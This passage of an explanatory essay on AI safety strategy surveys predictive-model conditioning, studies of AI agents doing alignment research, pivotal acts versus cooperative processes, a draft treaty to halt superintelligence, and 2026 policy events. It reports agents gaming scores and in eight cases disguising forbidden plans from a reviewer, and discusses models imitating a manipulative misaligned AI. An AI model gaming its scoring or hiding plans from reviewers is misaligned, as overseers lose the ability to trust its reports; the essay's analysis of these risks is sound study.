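*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) works out this proposal for a model that only makes predictions. It compares a language model to a system that predicts what a set of cameras will show. The language model's "cameras" are the process that collected its training text from the internet. To predict that text well, the model needs some picture of the world that produced it, including the people who write.

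People steer such a model by conditioning it, which means giving it an observation and having it predict what would go with it:

1. A researcher describes something that would accompany good research, such as the title, date and web address of a post on a respected alignment forum.
2. The model infers what sort of world would contain that post, and who would have written it.
3. It produces the text those people would most probably have written.
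4. Researchers check the text and use whatever is good.

Small changes to the observation a model is conditioned on can change its output a lot. When Hubinger and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the heading "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", it wrote that no single solution exists and added some generalities. When they presented the same heading as a technical report from ARC, an alignment research group, it wrote a text that claimed to contain a solution. But people can condition a model only on what could be observed, so they can ask for a paper that experts praised but not for one that is correct.

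A modest version of this approach would use a model to imitate one researcher who is always well rested and in a good mood. A more ambitious version would predict years of work under conditions nobody wants to live through. For example, the model could predict what alignment researchers would write after a nuclear war had destroyed the AI industry, and people could read the results without the war taking place.

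Hubinger and colleagues also list other uses that might be pivotal:

- **Warning.** People couldn't trust a prediction that the world will look fine after a new AI is launched, because the AI might fake what the cameras show. They could probably trust a prediction of ruin, and might then persuade the developer not to launch.
- **Persuasion.** The model could predict which arguments would get other developers to slow down or join forces. The same method could also make false claims more convincing.
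- **Technology.** The model might help people achieve whole brain emulation or nanotechnology, though it is unclear what they should do next.
- **Money.** Its owners could profit from predicting new technologies, then fund safety research or hire researchers away from dangerous projects.

The last two uses leave most of the pivotal act undone. The warning is more promising because people would do the rest, but a developer could ignore it if they didn't trust the model.

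### When the model predicts another AI

Hubinger and colleagues worry most that the model might predict the output of another AI instead of a person. In their example, the players of an exceptionally strong game of chess would most likely have been exceptional people in 1990, but almost certainly programs by 2022. Similarly, as AI improves, a brilliant alignment paper becomes more likely to be the work of an AI. If the model infers that the author is a misaligned superintelligence, it will try to predict what that system would publish, which might be a paper designed to manipulate its readers.

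Taking advice from a model that imitates a hostile superintelligence can be dangerous even if the model isn't superintelligent. A human researcher doing their best to imitate one would also be a bad source of advice.

The risk rises with the difficulty of the request. If *h* is the chance that people produce a given paper this year, and *a* is the chance that a hidden misaligned AI does, then the share of predictions that imitate the AI is *a*/(*a* + *h*). With invented figures:

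| What people ask for | *h* | *a* | Share that imitates a misaligned AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| A useful ordinary paper | 1 in 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.02% |
| A major advance | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1% |
| A full solution to alignment | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 91% |

Asking about the future makes *a* larger, because the future probably contains more powerful AI. Without a remedy, the method would therefore be "only safe if we were already going to be safe", as Hubinger and colleagues put it. The predictions would be trustworthy only if misaligned AIs were unlikely to appear, and in that case the world would have been fine without them.

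Their main remedy is to describe situations in which people do the research without advanced AI. For instance, the model might receive reports that an earthquake in Taiwan had greatly reduced the chip supply. But a very strange set of reports might suggest that a hostile AI had invented them. People would also have to balance this danger against that of asking for too little, because a rival might cause a catastrophe while they collected ordinary papers.

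Hubinger and colleagues claim to know how to use predictive models safely only up to the level of capability that people could eventually reach without AI. That could still be enough to solve alignment, because a good predictive model might do some of the work that Yudkowsky thinks human scientists don't have time to do.

It would not make anyone else careful. Rivals would soon have equally good models, and asking a reckless question costs much less than training a model. Even a member of the original team might ask the model for share prices in the year they plan to retire, and get text that a hostile AI would have written. Companies have also trained models to act as AI assistants instead, and Hubinger and colleagues consider it highly unsafe to ask a predictive model to predict an AI.

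### Keeping safety research ahead

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *AI for AI safety* (2025), makes a more general case that doesn't depend on a pure predictor. He describes two feedback loops. In one, AI helps developers build more capable AI, which helps them build still more capable AI. In the other, AI that is safe to use helps people make the next AI safe, measure its risks and hold back its development when necessary. Carlsmith wants the second loop to outpace the first or restrain it.

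The outcome depends on how much AI speeds up safety research relative to capabilities research. Suppose that at today's pace, alignment needs three more years of work and dangerous AI is four years away. If AI then makes capabilities research eight times as fast but safety research only three times as fast, dangerous AI arrives in six months and the alignment work takes a year. If both become eight times as fast, the alignment work takes four and a half months and finishes in time. In the first case, a six-month pause in capabilities research would let the alignment work finish just as dangerous AI arrives.

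Carlsmith hopes for a "sweet spot", a range of ability in which AI can greatly improve safety but cannot disempower humanity. This resembles the condition for a pivotal weak act, but Carlsmith allows for countermeasures, such as monitoring and better computer security, so the AI needn't be passively safe. His plan could therefore succeed even if Yudkowsky's claim about weak AI is true.

The sweet spot might not exist, or developers might pass through it too quickly to benefit. A commenter on the essay objected that Carlsmith draws one line for how capable AI is and another for how capable it can safely be, when each developer has its own pair of lines and humanity's survival depends on all of them.

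### Ten failures with a score

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) provides the best evidence that AI can do some alignment research. Two of the three work with Anthropic, whose models they used. Chen, Wen and Kirchner chose ten kinds of bad behaviour that existing tests can measure, including deceiving users, flattering them by agreeing with their false beliefs, and complying with disguised harmful requests.

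For each behaviour, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to find a better way to train a small language model of roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters. In each round, an agent read earlier results, proposed a method and wrote it up. After an AI monitor approved the code, the agent trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and a separate program scored it on three to five tests. The agents worked for up to 48 hours and could read one another's findings. They were not allowed to copy answers from a stronger model, use test data or submit a model that had become significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

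The agents reduced all ten behaviours. Their leading methods also improved results on a test the agents had never seen, and the methods chosen for further checks still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 people who had worked in technical AI safety for 2.5 years on average. They submitted 30 ideas for seven of the ten behaviours, spending up to eight hours on each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Starting the agents from a human idea didn't improve their results.

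The comparison gave the agents an advantage. They could learn from each attempt, and their result was the best of roughly 150 scored methods, so it was inflated by luck. The human researchers submitted an idea and never saw how it performed. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest a division of labour in which people choose or build the tests, agents search for methods and people refine them. This could save a lot of money and time, since an agent costs about $4 an hour and the human researchers were paid $150 an hour.

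In a smaller experiment, a weaker model helped to align a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts by Sonnet, the best resulting model, trained on only about 2,400 examples, scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten behaviours, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. However, Sonnet was working to improve the score on this kind of audit, whereas Anthropic's training had to cover much more than those ten behaviours.

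Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods (2.4%) and excluded them all. In most cases, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged model to try to get a higher score by chance, but in eight it had tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. The researchers warn that an agent that pursued a high score more aggressively might manipulate the scoring or hide its cheating better.

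### Two questions without a score

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested the same model on work that no program could score. They took the central questions from two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet published. One question was how far people can control the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when the data given to a certain kind of model no longer resemble its training data.

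Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, $3,000 for its own computation, more computing power for experiments, and internet access. The original authors then scored its papers as conference reviewers would, on a scale from 1 to 6. They gave the paper on personas a 2 and the paper on detection a 1, both clear rejections.

The agents had done all the engineering. They had reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and run hundreds of experiments. The original authors found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own. The agents' problems began when early experiments failed. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of open exploration but settled on an approach after five hours. Both agents tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets, gave up on the ambitious ideas and never started over, although each had more than half of its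 $3,000 budget left at the end.

AI reviewers found many of the faults that the human experts later criticised, and the agents responded by adding caveats and making smaller claims. In the paper on detection, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found none that worked and argued that no such signal could work. Viet Nguyen, an author of the original study, called this "a huge leap". The same mistake would be very dangerous in alignment research, where an agent might try a few tests for hidden hostile goals, find nothing and conclude that a new model has none.

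One encouraging sign was that Kirgis and colleagues found no significant attempt by the agents to make the results look better than they were. The agents also abandoned attractive claims when the evidence went against them.

Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the work, and they already had their own answers to the questions. Some of the study's leaders are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself to superintelligence. The team published the reviews and survey responses so others could check their judgement. They also repeated one test with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which made most of the same mistakes.

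Since Chen and Kirgis tested the same model, the kind of task probably explains much of the difference between their results. Claude did well when people had already defined success as a number and could measure it within an hour, but badly when it had to decide what would count as an answer. Kirgis's agents also had to write a complete paper, so comparing the two studies doesn't isolate the effect of having a score.

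### Marking answers that nobody understands

There may be no experts who already know the answers to the most important alignment questions. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and two colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that AI could therefore produce a convincing but false case that a dangerous system is safe, even without trying to deceive anyone.

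Some tasks have a clear standard of success, such as proving a theorem. For others, people must use their judgement. They judge some things very well, such as whether a picture contains a bus, but are much less reliable at deciding whether a set of experiments shows that a future AI will behave well. If developers train an AI on judgements of this second kind, it learns to produce work that people approve of, and its remaining mistakes will tend to be ones people don't notice.

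Scientists in other fields also make mistakes, and usually correct them when an experiment fails or a machine doesn't work. Physicists believed for decades in an invisible substance that carried light, then gave up the idea. But developers can't safely learn that a superintelligence is misaligned by releasing it and seeing what happens.

More research doesn't necessarily solve alignment. Suppose people start with even odds that a new model is secretly hostile, and then read ten papers, each of which, taken alone, would halve those odds. If the papers are independent, the chance of hostility falls to about 0.1%. If all ten rely on the same doubtful assumption and count as only one paper's worth of evidence, the chance is still 33%. Copies of one AI are especially likely to share assumptions. In Chen's study, 98% of the methods for reducing sycophancy used the same basic approach.

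In a later essay, *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith responds that much of alignment research is like ordinary experimental science, which people are fairly good at judging. The rest is closer to philosophy, where people mostly have to think about an argument and often disagree. He would have AI do a huge amount of the experimental work first and use that work to develop better ways of judging the rest. For example, two AIs might debate a claim until a person only has to decide one disputed step.

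This is a reasonable order of work, and it doesn't require people to judge the hardest questions straight away. Bowkis and colleagues reply that some of the smaller steps will still require difficult judgements, and that existing debate methods don't include a way to combine many uncertain answers that depend on one another. But people can test proposed solutions on problems that experts understand and non-experts don't. If debate helped the non-experts reach the experts' answers, that would be some evidence that it could help experts judge a more capable AI.

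Carlsmith also points out that companies need to evaluate AI's work in every science, including their own capabilities research. They may therefore fund part of the solution, and until someone finds one, poor evaluation will slow capabilities research too. It will probably slow capabilities research less than alignment research, since developers can often tell from a model's test scores whether it has become more capable.

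### How limited the helper would be

An alignment researcher must understand people as well as programming and AI experiments, so Hubinger's STEM AI couldn't do this work. Hubinger's pure predictor may have no goals, but even it needs a detailed model of the world. Chen's agents were general models that wrote and ran their own code, like the agents that attacked Hugging Face, and would need similar restraints.

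People can still limit such a helper's tools, internet access and time on each task. These limits make it easier to control, but they don't make it narrow AI. Yudkowsky's critics can therefore cite this approach to argue that people could control a useful general AI, but not to show that a weak one would be enough.

Connor Leahy and colleagues, whom Carlsmith quotes, think people must solve alignment before they can safely rely on AI to solve it. Carlsmith answers that the AI only has to be as good at alignment research as the best people. Making such a system safe should be no harder than making a superintelligence safe, and is probably much easier. If people can't make it safe, they couldn't have aligned a superintelligence on their own either.

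Those who expect gradual progress would use each generation of AI to align a slightly stronger one. A method that works on one generation then only has to keep working across a small increase in capability. Chen's results support this for models up to 4.7 times as large, and for one pair of models where the student was slightly more capable than the teacher. They don't show whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks. Experiments on present models also can't show what happens when an AI becomes better than people at noticing and defeating tests.

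Small steps also create more chances for mistakes. If each generation's safety assessment had an independent 2% chance of being fatally wrong, the total risk over ten generations would be about 18%. People could reduce this risk by pausing to check at each step, but they would lose part of their lead over rivals.

### When safety research would be pivotal

A better way to stop chatbots from flattering their users is one of the many useful contributions that Arbital warns about. A complete and practical solution to alignment would be different, because other developers could copy it. In the earlier example, ten developers each have a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. Suppose a new method cuts this to 0.5% for anyone who uses it.

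| Developers that use the method | Chance of at least one catastrophe |
|---|---|
| None | 40% |
| One | 37% |
| Five | 25% |
| All ten | 5% |

The discovery would be pivotal only if nearly everyone used it. It would have to be cheap and easy enough for rivals to adopt or for governments to require, but it wouldn't have to stop any rival, which makes it an exception to Yudkowsky's first premise. A method that needed a few thousand examples might spread quickly, but one that delayed each new model by a year probably wouldn't spread without a law. No method would protect people from a developer who deliberately built a dangerous AI.

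A good enough helper might count as pivotal before it had solved anything, since Yudkowsky says this of very fast software researchers. To meet that standard, AI agents would have to do much better on questions like those Kirgis and colleagues set, and do so repeatedly on alignment problems. Reviewers would also have to show that they could catch errors that another team had deliberately hidden in a large body of AI-written research. Finally, researchers would need to use experiments on weaker models to correctly predict how stronger ones will behave, for several generations in a row. Chen's experiments are a small step towards such predictions.

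Research could be valuable even if it failed to make AI safe. Carlsmith notes that automated researchers could gather evidence that alignment is too hard for people and their AI helpers to solve in time, which would give governments a reason to stop AI development. This requires less of the AI, because it is much easier for people to recognise a clear demonstration of dangerous behaviour than to confirm that a superhuman system has none left to find.

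## One actor or many

Evidence that alignment is too hard to solve in time would help only if governments and companies acted on it. Most of the routes described so far leave the decisive step to a single group, such as a laboratory with a molecular machine or a state with AI police. Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, agrees that humanity has to change course but objects to having one group force the change.

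### What the intention does to a laboratory

Critch (2022), in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*, considers a laboratory that plans to use AGI to shut down every other AGI project by force. He uses “force” to mean anything that violates other people's property or the norms of public communication, including hacking, tiny robots that destroy chips, automated media campaigns and threats. He argues that such a plan does harm for years before anyone carries it out, and even if nobody ever does.

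Rivals would hear of the plan, because staff change jobs and talk. The rivals would expect an attack on their computers and might fear for their own safety, so they would take more risks to finish first. The laboratory would also need staff who were willing to break the law for what they saw as the greater good, and such people might turn on their employer. In his follow-up, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch imagines a chief executive wondering whether an employee will sneak out with a thumb drive and use an AGI against the company. Once the staff had a powerful system, they would feel pressure to use it before their rivals could defend themselves.

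A rough calculation shows that these side effects could outweigh a plan's benefits. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 40%, a laboratory's plan has a 20% chance of working, and success would cut the risk to 5%. Without side effects, the plan lowers the overall risk to 33%. But if fear of the plan raises the risk to more than about 49% in the cases where it fails, the world would be safer without it. Critch doesn't estimate this effect. It would be smaller if the rivals were already racing as fast as they could for commercial reasons.

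Critch also finds a gap in the argument for such plans. He accepts that AGI could cause human extinction and that one safe developer doesn't protect the world from the others, but he denies that the safe developer therefore has to destroy the others' hardware. On the way to AGI, the safe developer would probably develop surprising abilities that it could show to influential outsiders, who could then help to regulate every developer. Critch wants humanity to have ways of disabling hardware in an emergency, but he doesn't want AI companies to plan to build them.

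A commenter replied that people who favour forcible acts have considered the outsiders but expect them to remain unconvinced. Saying that the job belongs to the United Nations doesn't help, the commenter argued, if nobody can get the United Nations to care.

Another commenter described a trade-off between technical and political ability, in which a plan with less of one needs more of the other. Someone with unlimited technical ability wouldn't need political support, and someone with unlimited political power wouldn't need AI, but realistic plans need some of both. On this view, burning all GPUs is a plan for people with hardly any political support. People with a lot of support might need only a narrow AI, or none.

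### The AI immune system

Critch's alternative is a pivotal process, in which many institutions together bring about a change that one institution might otherwise have forced on the world. His example is an "AI immune system", in which the internet is much more secure and a network of devices is ready to disable any equipment that appears to be running rogue AI agents, using non-nuclear electromagnetic pulses that damage electronics. Creating this system would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed all of it, and a pivotal process if several states and companies each designed, built or installed a part.

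Critch thinks the process would be safer because the world would change a piece at a time, and easier because no single group would alarm everyone else. He asks readers to assume that the finished system would protect humanity, since his argument is about how to get it built.

Yudkowsky did not concede this. In a comment under the post, he asked what "way more secure" meant. He also asked how "the world global dictatorship" running the emitters would monitor every computer, what it would do to countries that refused, and who would control its weapons. He said he uses "burn all GPUs" as his example to be frank about how frightening such plans are, and that Critch's plan might be less frightening but was too vague for anyone to tell.

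Yudkowsky is right that the example leaves out the hardest part, though a shared system doesn't always need a world government. Countries run international aviation by enforcing common standards on their own airlines. But an airline that ignores the standards mostly endangers its own passengers, whereas one rogue AI could endanger everyone. If a country refused to install emitters, the others would have to accept a gap in the system or use force.

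Another commenter, who had worked on hardware and software systems, suspected that a non-nuclear pulse device would still need an explosive warhead, so a false alarm might mean firing a missile, possibly into another country. The commenter also thought engineers could make the monitoring network hard to hack. Separate machines would inspect internet traffic, and each could send only encrypted alerts in a fixed format to a central computer that outsiders couldn't reach. A person would review every alert. An attacker who took over one machine could do little more than fake or suppress an alert.

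The harder problem is deciding what the machines should look for. To limit both false alarms and missed threats, engineers must keep updating the detector for new kinds of AI, and a rogue AI could attack those engineers. Narrow AI is an obvious candidate for the detector, but the system would then rely on narrow AI most where attackers had the strongest reason to defeat it.

### Many small reductions in risk

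Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, thinks the search for a pivotal act is a mistake. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he argues that aligned AI systems could greatly reduce the risk from unaligned AI through a combination of actions, none of them pivotal by itself. They could advance alignment research, demonstrate convincingly that unaligned AI is dangerous, and use up "free energy", his term for the opportunities that an unaligned AI might have exploited to grow explosively.

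He also objects to the power that Yudkowsky's examples require. A laboratory that could force everyone to give up powerful computers could also dictate a new world order. Governments would correctly see it as a threat to their existence, and Christiano expects a much more effective response from them than Yudkowsky does. He admits that getting such a restriction through ordinary politics would be an unusual success, but he puts its probability above Yudkowsky's overall estimate of humanity's chance of survival.

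Christiano isn't optimistic about politics, however. He says a ban on powerful AI would require countries to cooperate in a way they have often failed to, even when the stakes were clear and cheating was less tempting. In 2019 he thought humanity had an even chance of rising to a new challenge with very large stakes, but the COVID-19 pandemic made him less confident.

Whether small reductions are enough depends on whether they keep coming. Suppose the risk of an AI catastrophe starts at 10% a year:

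| What happens to the yearly risk | Chance of surviving 20 years | Chance of surviving indefinitely |
|---|---|---|
| It stays at 10% | 12% | 0% |
| One measure halves it at the start, and nothing else changes | 36% | 0% |
| It falls by a fifth every year | 60% | 60% |
| One act ends it after the first year | 90% | 90% |

If the yearly risk starts at 10% and falls by a fifth each year, it drops by only two percentage points in the first year, too little to count as a pivotal act. In the long run, though, this lowers the risk far more than halving it once. But AI also becomes more dangerous over time. If new capabilities raised the yearly risk by a quarter while safety measures lowered it by a fifth, the two would cancel out and the risk would stay at 10%. Christiano's approach needs safety measures to lower the risk faster than new capabilities raise it for as long as the danger lasts, whereas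 a pivotal act has to succeed only once.

### Whether the concept misleads

Christiano says the search for single pivotal acts leads to unrealistic stories about the future and unrealistic ideas of what AI companies should do. A commenter under Critch's follow-up similarly complained that people looking for one dramatic event stop asking which small changes would together shift how developers behave. Some critics compare AI safety to safety at a nuclear power station, where a heroic team of firefighters might prevent a meltdown, but most of the safety comes from layers of ordinary precautions.

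Rob Bensinger of MIRI defended the concept of pivotal acts in the same discussion. He would choose a process if it turned out to be most promising, but he doesn't want people to rule out acts beforehand. He expects humanity to need something fairly local and discrete, though less extreme than melting all GPUs. He also worries that a plan with many steps and participants is harder to check for flaws, and that committees will slow down projects that have little time.

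Bensinger distinguishes two meanings of "safer". An action can be less likely to cause a disaster itself, or it can make a disaster from any cause less likely. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, American regulators blocked tests for the virus. This reduced the harm from bad tests, but the lack of testing led to much more harm. Similarly, a careful AI project that refuses to attempt a pivotal act is less likely to cause a catastrophe itself, but it may leave the world exposed to a careless project.

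He also worries that people will stop discussing pivotal acts if their colleagues treat the subject as villainous. If humanity then turns out to need one, somebody will have to improvise it at the last minute. This is a good reason to study pivotal acts openly, but it doesn't answer Critch's point about developers, because a company that plans to carry out a pivotal act threatens others, while a researcher who compares possible acts doesn't.

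Arbital defines a pivotal act by whether it drastically improves humanity's prospects, not by how many actors carry it out, so a treaty between many governments could qualify.

### A draft agreement to halt

MIRI itself has proposed such a treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) contains a full draft. The United States and China would lead the coalition and each hold a veto. Members would promise not to develop superintelligence or do anything that brings it substantially closer. The halt would last until researchers had a long record of solving alignment problems, which might take decades.

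The agreement would have to cover the whole world. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China stopped, somebody else would probably catch up in a couple of years.

The main limits concern how much computation a developer may use to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic):

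| Training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10<sup>22</sup> operations | Developers need no permission |
| Between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve, and developers may use only methods on an approved list |
| Over 10<sup>24</sup> | Governments ban it |
| Over 10<sup>23</sup> of further training on a model that predates the agreement | Governments ban it |

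The upper limit is low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train. People could keep using existing models, including the 50 to 100 that had exceeded the limit by mid-2025, but they couldn't improve them much.

Governments can enforce these limits only if they know where the chips are. Within 120 days, they would have to put every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s (leading Nvidia AI chips) in a declared facility and monitor it. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals. A hidden cluster of that size would need about a week to reach the lower limit and two years to reach the upper one.

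Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could easily find sites with 100,000 chips, and probably sites with 10,000. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. New chips would be easier to track, because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print them. But China is developing its own supply chain.

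Inspectors at the declared facilities would check that nobody was using the chips for forbidden training. They could install cameras, measure electricity use and network traffic, and repeat some of the work the owner claimed to have done. If they couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

Better algorithms would gradually weaken these limits, as they would any long halt. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given result falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, after five years, a result that once took 10<sup>24</sup> operations would take about 4 × 10<sup>21</sup>, which 16 H100s could perform in three days.

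The draft therefore bans research that advances general AI. Governments would interview researchers, protect whistleblowers and look for unfamiliar methods in the training runs they inspect. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do such research. Enforcing this ban is probably the weakest part of the verification, because people and their ideas are much easier to hide than data centres.

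The coalition could exempt narrow AI that it judged safe, such as self-driving cars and medical technology, even from the upper limit. A project like AlphaFold, which used little computation, could continue without permission. Larger projects would have to convince inspectors that they were narrow. A company might describe a general system as a medical one, so the inspectors would have to decide whether a system's abilities would stay within its domain.

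The draft also assumes that governments stop before anyone has trained a dangerous model. If such a model already exists, governments have to control how people run it as well as limit training, which would be more intrusive. The July 2026 break-in suggests that it may soon be too late for training limits alone, or may be too late already.

Yudkowsky's question about countries that refuse applies here too. His colleagues answer that members would deny outsiders AI chips and use diplomacy and sanctions. If those failed, members could disrupt a project working towards superintelligence. Scher and colleagues admit that governments might abuse these powers. They argue that the present course is worse, because the first aligned superintelligence might put as few as one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology in history.

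### Whether people could do it alone

If such a halt lasted and people used it to solve alignment, it would be a pivotal act that required no advanced AI. Many of the methods it would need are already in use. The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors nuclear sites with more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals, and arms-control treaties have let rival powers inspect each other's missile factories.

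Yudkowsky's second premise, that people can't stop AI developers now, is therefore better read as a forecast about politics, which could change, than as a limit on human ability. Governments have far more power than any company, and the United States and China could together put great pressure on the rest of the world. But governments don't want to stop AI developers. Scher and colleagues agree that the political will doesn't exist, but believe it could if leaders understood the danger.

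Narrow AI couldn't give states the will to reach an agreement, but it might make one easier to accept. A program might help inspectors decide where to look. It might also examine confidential data inside a facility and report only whether the owner had broken the rules, which would help states that fear inspectors will steal their secrets.

Such help could determine whether a state joins a halt. Suppose a government values a halt that everyone obeys at +10, a halt in which its rival cheats at −30, and an ordinary race at 0. It should join only if it is more than 75% confident that the rival will comply. At 60% confidence, joining is worth −6. If better monitoring raised its confidence to 90%, joining would be worth +6. A passively safe program could therefore make the difference between a race and a halt. That is about as close to a pivotal weak act as any proposal comes, but it would work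 only on governments that already preferred a halt everyone obeys over a race.

### Deterrence by sabotage

States that couldn't agree might still restrain one another with threats. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe a form of deterrence they call mutual assured AI malfunction. A state that tried to gain control of the world through AI would expect its rivals to sabotage the project. They might begin with spying and covert cyberattacks, and could eventually bomb the data centres. This deterrence wouldn't require states to trust one another, or any single state to defeat all the others.

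The name recalls nuclear deterrence, which discourages states from using weapons they already have, but sabotage has to stop a project before it succeeds. Rivals must therefore notice the project in time, agree on what counts as going too far and be able to do lasting damage. If they only ruined a three-month training run, they might delay the project by only three months.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, doubt that states would carry out such threats. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is unclear whether cyberattacks would be enough. The two leading countries both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either starting a war over research that seems harmless. That could change if one side could see that the other's AI was rapidly improving itself. A state might then risk nuclear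 war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, to avoid being permanently dominated.

Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would create three dangers: a country might lose the race, war might break out, or everyone might lose control of AI. Sabotage might reduce the risks of losing the race and losing control, but increase the risk of war. States also can't count AI systems as they count missiles, so both sides might enter a conflict expecting to win. Taiwan adds to the danger because it produces so many advanced chips and is already a possible cause of war between the United States and China.

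A program that detects what a data centre is doing can reassure a rival under an agreement, but under deterrence the rival can use it to work out when and where to attack. Narrow AI could also find weaknesses in a rival's computers, but a tool that can disable a superpower's data centres isn't passively safe.

The two arrangements can also be combined. Scher and colleagues want chips kept in a limited number of known places, partly because the chips would be easier to disable if a country broke the agreement. The threat of attack would then support rules that everyone had accepted, and a state would know what it had to do to avoid one.

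Rendall and colleagues see some room for cooperation because they don't think China is obviously racing towards superintelligence. They warn that American talk of a race could provoke one. They are less confident about a long halt, since better algorithms will probably eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. They suggest that joint research on AI safety might succeed even if other cooperation fails. It would make whoever reached superintelligence first more likely to know how to align it, and would require much less trust than a halt.

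### What governments and companies agreed to in 2026

In 2026 some leaders of AI companies moved towards cooperation but promised very little. On 12 September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that companies let outside evaluators work inside them, that the industry coordinate the pace of progress, and that governments cooperate worldwide. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) reports that Anthropic committed only to letting in evaluators, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. Evaluators can make it harder for a company to hide a problem, but they don't force it to slow down.

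President Trump was less receptive. Rendall and colleagues quote him as saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and insisting that the United States would stay ahead of China.

Even so, his government began talking to China about the subject. On 25 September, after a summit between Trump and President Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). This resembles the start of the plan that Scher and colleagues propose, in which transparency and confidence-building measures come first and a full halt comes only later. But an agreement to talk doesn't limit what either country may build.

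Four days later, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord on superintelligence at the White House. The companies promised internal controls and outside auditors. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court.

Some laws do bind developers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). But it doesn't cap the size of a training run, and a state law can't restrain developers who operate only abroad.

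These events give Critch some support. AI systems showed abilities that alarmed people outside the companies. Governments and rival developers responded by talking to one another, and no one used force. The events also support the commenter who doubted that outsiders would do enough. A company that signed the accord can still train a more powerful model whenever it chooses, and so can either government in the dialogue.
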